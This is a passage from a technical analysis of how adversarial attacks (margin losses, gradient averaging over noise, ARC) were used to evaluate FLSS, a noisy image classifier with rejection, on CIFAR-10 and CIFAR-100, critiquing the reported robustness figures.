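- APGD-DLR divides the lead of the strongest wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect.
- PGD-CW raises the strongest wrong class's logit relative to the true class's logit.
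- GAMA-PGD widens the same kind of lead in the probabilities and, in its early steps, also pushes the output away from the output for the clean image.
- GAMA-MT is a version of GAMA-PGD that aims at several wrong classes in turn.

PGD-CW and the two GAMA attacks are the margin attacks that exposed the most errors after rejection. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that this is because rejection depends on the margin between classes. The gradients show how this could work. Suppose a noisy prediction for a photograph of a dog gives "dog" 0.30, "cat" 0.30, "horse" 0.25 and "deer" 0.15. The losses push the logits as follows:

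| Class | Cross-entropy | Margin between "cat" and "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | −0.70 | −1 |
| Cat | +0.30 | +1 |
| Horse | +0.25 | 0 |
| Deer | +0.15 | 0 |

Cross-entropy and the margin loss both reduce the votes for "dog", but cross-entropy raises "cat" and "horse" almost equally, so the votes may be too divided for either class to reach the 33 needed for acceptance. The margin loss pushes up only one class.

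The results on the 1,000 images fit this explanation. Using all six attacks instead of PGD alone lowered the share of correct votes only from 53.3% to 50.4% but raised FW from 20.5 to 33.1, so most of the extra damage came from getting wrong votes past the threshold. Some of that damage must come from having six attempts at each image, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

The earlier AWP comparison, where FW rose by 13.6 points with margin attacks in the set, is better evidence because it used five attacks in one test and six in the other. In *Supplementary Material*, the 2021 appendix to the FLSS paper, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues also report that FLSS had 72.40% accuracy on accepted inputs under five attacks. That figure is hard to compare with the others because the five attacks include PGD with 100 steps, which by itself left accuracy between 65.65% and 67.89%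 in other tests, and a set of attacks cannot be weaker than one of its members. The five-attack test probably used a different trained network, since its clean accuracy without sampling was 80.22% instead of 80.51%.

### Averaging the gradient over the noise

Random noise can also weaken an attack by making its gradients unreliable. A step that fools the network under one noise vector may be useless under the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws before each step:

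$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(C(x^t,\epsilon_j),y\big)\Big)\Big).$$

With one draw ($m=1$), this is the ordinary PGD attack on a stochastic classifier. Addepalli and colleagues compared it with versions that average over 10, 50 and 100 draws. All figures below are percentage accuracies under attack.

| Draws per step | CIFAR-10, before rejection | CIFAR-10, accepted inputs | CIFAR-100, before rejection | CIFAR-100, accepted inputs |
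|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.00 | 65.65 | 29.16 | 47.83 |
| 10 | 54.40 | 66.61 | 30.16 | 53.96 |
| 50 | 54.60 | 66.82 | 30.00 | 53.95 |
| 100 | 54.60 | 67.12 | 30.08 | 54.01 |

In this test, averaging gradients over several draws made the attack weaker in every case. The paper concludes that gradients from a single draw are reliable enough to produce strong attacks, but this can't be the whole explanation, because averaging should then have made no difference.

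On CIFAR-10, the 1.5-point difference between one draw and 100 is small enough to ignore. The accuracy of accepted inputs under PGD with 100 steps varied by more than that across three separate tests (65.65%, 67.40% and 67.89%). On CIFAR-100, the two reported figures for the single-draw attack differ by only 0.17 points (47.83% and 48.00%), so a rise of 6.2 points needs an explanation.

Almost all of that rise appears by ten draws. Accuracy before rejection changed by only a point, so the averaged attack still made the vote wrong nearly as often, but the classifier accepted fewer wrong answers. If FC stayed the same, FW must have fallen by about 22%.

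A mismatched objective could produce this pattern. Averaging may have made the attack better at raising the cross-entropy loss, which takes votes from the true class without directing them to a particular wrong class. The votes might then have scattered across the 99 wrong classes, causing more of the altered images to be rejected. If this explanation is right, the average loss reached by each attack and the MPR should both rise with more draws, but both figures are missing. If the loss fell instead, the averaged attack was searching badly, perhaps because its step size no longer suited the smoother gradient.

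The test also covers only PGD with the cross-entropy loss, so it does not show whether one draw is enough for the entropy attack or for attacks that imitate another image's features.

### The order of averaging

EOT calculates a loss for each draw and averages the gradients. An attacker could instead average the predictions and calculate one loss, which is how Däubener and Fischer write the attack on a stochastic classifier:

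$$\nabla_x L\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}C(x,\epsilon_j),\,y\Big).$$

They note that the two orders agree for a linear loss, such as the margin against a fixed class, but generally differ for cross-entropy.

Whether an attack averages losses or predictions matters when the classifier takes a vote. Suppose the true class gets a probability of 0.90 in one draw and 0.01 in a second. The second draw is already misclassified, so the attacker needs to change the first. If the attack averages the losses, about 91% of the gradient on the true class's logit goes to the second draw. If it averages the predictions first, about 90% goes to the first draw.

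Addepalli and colleagues averaged gradients, and most of that average came from predictions that were already wrong. Single-draw PGD has the same bias over many steps, so the bias does not explain why averaging made the attack weaker on CIFAR-100. The bias does suggest that both attacks could be improved.

The order of averaging and calculating entropy also matters for attacks that try to force rejections. Averaging the gradient of RA1's entropy over many draws would still maximise the mean entropy of single predictions. To reward disagreement between draws, the attack would have to average the probabilities first and then calculate the entropy of that average.

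### How sampling changes the direction of an attack

Däubener and Fischer explain the value of extra draws with geometry. An attacker calculates a change $\delta$ from one set of draws, but the defence classifies the altered image using another set. For a classifier with linear scores, write $G_c(x)$ for the gap between the score of the true class and the score of class $c$. The distance the attacker must move the image along $\delta$ before class $c$ overtakes the true class is

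$$r_c=\frac{G_c(x)}{\|\nabla G_c(x)\|_2\,\cos\alpha_c},$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the angle between the attack and the most direct route to the boundary at the moment of classification. If the boundary is 0.5 away and the angle is 60 degrees, the change must have a length of 1. At 90 degrees or more, no length is enough.

Averaging over more draws makes the attack direction less random and usually shrinks the angle. In Däubener and Fischer's experiments, accuracy under attack fell as they used more draws to calculate the attack. Some angle remained because the defence was still sampling its own noise. They add that an attack with many steps uses many draws in total, so it may need only a few per step.

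The number of draws the defence uses should matter much less. More draws shrink the angle, which helps the attacker, but they also shorten the average gradient, which cancels the benefit. For a CIFAR-10 network with 60% dropout, accuracy under attack was 47.18% with one draw at test time and 47.02% with 100. The prediction was less accurate for another type of random network on images of clothing, where accuracy rose from 44.67% to 47.96%. FLSS's designers varied the number of draws from 10 to 100,000, and accuracy on accepted inputs stayed between about 54% and 56.5%.

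This theory could explain why EOT might not help against FLSS, since averaging adds little when the gradients already point in similar directions. But it doesn't explain why averaging would hurt, and it covers misclassification, not whether enough votes agree for the system to answer. Däubener and Fischer mention FLSS as an example of smoothing, but their main experiments use other networks.

### When averaging is necessary

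In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested how much averaging matters. They reran published attacks on random defences using one draw per step, adjusting the number of steps and, where needed, the step size. The paper's appendix measures an attack's computation as the number of steps multiplied by the draws per step.

| Defence | Steps × draws in the original attack | Original success, % | Steps with one draw | Success with one draw, % |
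|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Random rescaling | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Random removal of activations | 500 × 10 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Noise test from *The Odds are Odd* | 100 × 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

An attack that draws new noise at every step averages over the noise across steps, and these defences were not random enough to prevent that. The detector in the last row is the most similar to FLSS, because it also uses noise to decide whether to reject an image. Both versions of the attack on that detector used 4,000 gradients. The version without averaging did slightly worse, but Gao and colleagues did not tune its step size further.

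Stronger noise changed the result. Gao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that used randomised smoothing with $\sigma=0.5$, trying to make it predict chosen wrong classes. With 1,000 gradients per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps with ten draws each, compared with 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each.

FLSS looks more like the weakly random defences. Its EOT attack used up to 10,000 gradients per image, 100 times as many as the standard attack, but did no better. This supports Addepalli and colleagues' interpretation for misclassification before rejection, where accuracy barely changed. The support does not extend to the results on accepted inputs, because a vote can remain wrong while its chance of passing the threshold changes.

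### Training that makes the noise harmless

A defence that adds noise usually has to train its network to tolerate that noise, or accuracy on clean images drops. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection the noise provides. If the network gives the same answer for every noise value, attacking it is the same as attacking a network without noise.

The paper proves the trade-off in a small example with two classes of numbers, centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can shift any number by up to 1. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, moves the decision boundary to suit the noisy inputs, and takes a vote over many draws. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two before it.

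| Classifier | Clean accuracy, % | Correct answers that survive the attack, % | All inputs that stay correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |
| Noise, old boundary | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50 |
| Noise, new boundary | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50 |
| Noise, new boundary and vote | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |

The appendix gives both 67.7% and 70.4% for the second row, but its formula produces 70.4%. Noise seems to make the classifier more robust because the score excludes inputs the classifier already gets wrong, but half of all inputs survive the attack in every row. This share is exactly the same across rows because the attacker's limit is 1. With a larger limit, noise can increase the share that survives.

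Gao and colleagues also saw the trade-off in real image classifiers. Fine-tuning a network on noisy or transformed images improved its accuracy on clean images when the defence was in use, but also made attacks more successful.

FLSS trains for the same kind of tolerance. Its $KL_3$ and $KL_4$ terms reward predictions that stay the same with and without noise, and its vote averages out much of the remaining randomness. Under the six general attacks, sampling raised accuracy before rejection only from 50.64% to 51.00% on CIFAR-10 and left it at 25.57% on CIFAR-100. The noise therefore did little to hinder the attacks. It mainly helps choose which images to reject, while adversarial training provides most of the accuracy under attack. Gao and colleagues studied noise added before an ordinary network, so their theorem does not strictly cover FLSS, but these results are consistent with it.

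### When a better search gives a worse attack

Averaging can also lead an attack in the wrong direction. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) studies defences that hold several networks and choose one at random for each input. The usual attack on them applies PGD to the expected loss. With only a few networks, an attacker can calculate that expectation exactly, so the gradients are not noisy.

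If two linear classifiers have boundaries at right angles, each 0.8 from an image, an attacker who can make a change of Euclidean length 1 can fool either one by moving straight towards its boundary. The system is then wrong whenever it picks that classifier. But if the system picks each with equal probability, PGD on the expected loss in effect attacks an average classifier that the system never uses. It moves diagonally, gets only 0.71 closer to each boundary, and fools neither classifier.

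Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time. For each network, it estimates the shortest change that would fool it, combines that with the change found so far, and keeps the result only if the system's average accuracy does not rise. They prove that for linear two-class networks that all classify an input correctly, ARC finds a successful change whenever one exists, a guarantee that PGD on the expected loss does not have.

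On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, a random choice between two ResNet-20 networks seemed to have 61.10% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.66% for a single adversarially trained network. ARC lowered the pair's accuracy to 40.71%. For another set of three networks, accuracy fell from 43.36% under PGD to 14.88% under ARC.

PGD was slightly weaker when restarted from ten random points than with a single random start, leaving accuracy at 62.95% instead of 62.80%. The restarts could only find a higher expected loss, so improving the search did not strengthen the attack. FLSS's CIFAR-100 result may have a similar cause, but without the loss values this is only a guess.

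The noisy predictions in FLSS come from one encoder and one head, so they probably conflict less than predictions from separate networks. To cause a wrong answer, an attacker needs to move them all in roughly the same direction. To force a rejection, the attacker must instead move the predictions towards several classes, and their averaged gradients largely cancel, as in RA3. An attack in the style of ARC could fix 100 noise vectors, try changing the input towards different classes, and keep a change only if it lowered the largest vote count. Addepalli and colleagues report no attack that works this way.

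### A check that randomness makes less reliable

A defence can appear robust because its gradients are misleading, a problem known as gradient masking. One sign of masking is that an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, as Square beat PGD on Eustratiadis and colleagues' network. Square tries random changes to the input and keeps those that help the attack. Addepalli and colleagues found Square weaker than PGD against FLSS and took this as evidence against masking.

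The comparison with AWP, which has no random noise at test time, suggests a complication. The figures are accuracies before rejection.

| Dataset and network | PGD, 100 steps, % | Square, % |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 53.92 | 55.52 |
| CIFAR-10, FLSS | 54.61 | 70.40 |
| CIFAR-100, AWP | 31.28 | 30.96 |
| CIFAR-100, FLSS | 29.16 | 40.35 |

Square does about as well as PGD against AWP but much worse against FLSS. One likely reason is that random outputs obscure whether a small change helped. If so, Square was a weak test of FLSS's gradients, and a fairer version would hold one set of noise vectors fixed throughout the attack.

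Addepalli and colleagues' other checks are more reassuring. Accuracy under PGD fell to zero as they allowed larger changes to the input, and the loss under FGSM rose steadily with the size of the change. But both checks used the mean features without noise, so they suggest that the underlying network's gradients are reliable but do not test the vote or the rejection rule.

### Unequal conditions in the FLSS tests

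A6 pushed all the predictions for an image towards a single random class, whereas A1 could use the best of ten targets. The six general attacks raised wrong acceptances by 25.3 points over the estimated rate for clean images. If each of those extra images was vulnerable towards only one class, an equally strong attack that picked one of the ten classes at random would succeed on a tenth of them, or about 2.5 points, which is the rise that A6 caused. The match is partly luck, but it shows that a poor choice of target could explain the whole result.

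A6's loss also pushes every prediction towards the target, most strongly those that give the target the lowest probability, even though a wrong answer needs only 33 votes. The attacker would do better to ignore draws that are unlikely to change and work on those that are close to switching to the target. Maximising the target's average share in the sharpened predictions suggested earlier for forcing rejections would have that effect. The attacker could repeat this for each wrong class and keep the best result.

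RA2 and A5 each combine two aims, and the strength of such an attack can depend heavily on the weight given to each aim. Addepalli and colleagues do not report trying different weights. They also report using 100 steps for the general attacks but do not report the number for the specialised ones.

Most of the specialised attacks used one noise draw per step, and none of the six aimed at wrong acceptances used a margin loss. An attacker could add the margin to A1's objective or start A1 from an image found by GAMA-PGD. These combinations haven't been tried, so the results show only that these versions of the attacks were weak.

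Gao and colleagues recommend tuning standard attacks before building complicated ones, because this reveals the simplest attack that can break a defence. For FLSS, that would mean starting with the margin attacks, then replacing their loss with one based on the vote, while recording both the loss and the vote counts.

### Counting both kinds of failure on the same images

An attacker can choose a different aim for each image, so separate totals for forced rejections and wrong acceptances understate the risk. Consider four photographs of dogs, all classified correctly when unaltered:

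| Photograph | Result of the misclassification attack | Result of the rejection attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted as dog | Rejected |
| 2 | Accepted as cat | Rejected |
| 3 | Rejected | Accepted as dog |
| 4 | Accepted as dog | Accepted as dog |

Under each attack, the classifier still accepts two photographs and labels them correctly. Only the fourth photograph is accepted and labeled correctly under both attacks, so the combined FC is 25%, FW is 25% and MPR is 75%. Accuracy on accepted inputs is 67% under the misclassification attack, 100% under the rejection attack and 50% when the evaluator combines them.

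The totals alone are not enough to show this. If the first photograph had survived the rejection attack and the third had not, each attack's score would have been unchanged, but combined accuracy would have been 67%.

The same uncertainty affects the FLSS results. The six general attacks left FC at 41.1 and FW at 33.1, while RA1 left FC at 45.8 and FW at 8.6. If both sets of results also count the unaltered images, and about 67.7% of those are accepted and correct, the combined FC could be between 19.2 and 41.1. The combined FW would be at most 33.9, because most of RA1's wrong acceptances would also occur without an attack. Accuracy on accepted inputs would then be between 36% and 55%.

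An evaluator would need to record the result of every attack on every image, using the same noise vectors, to replace that range with one figure. The published accuracy of 55.39% is at the top of the range because it leaves out the attack that caused the most rejections.
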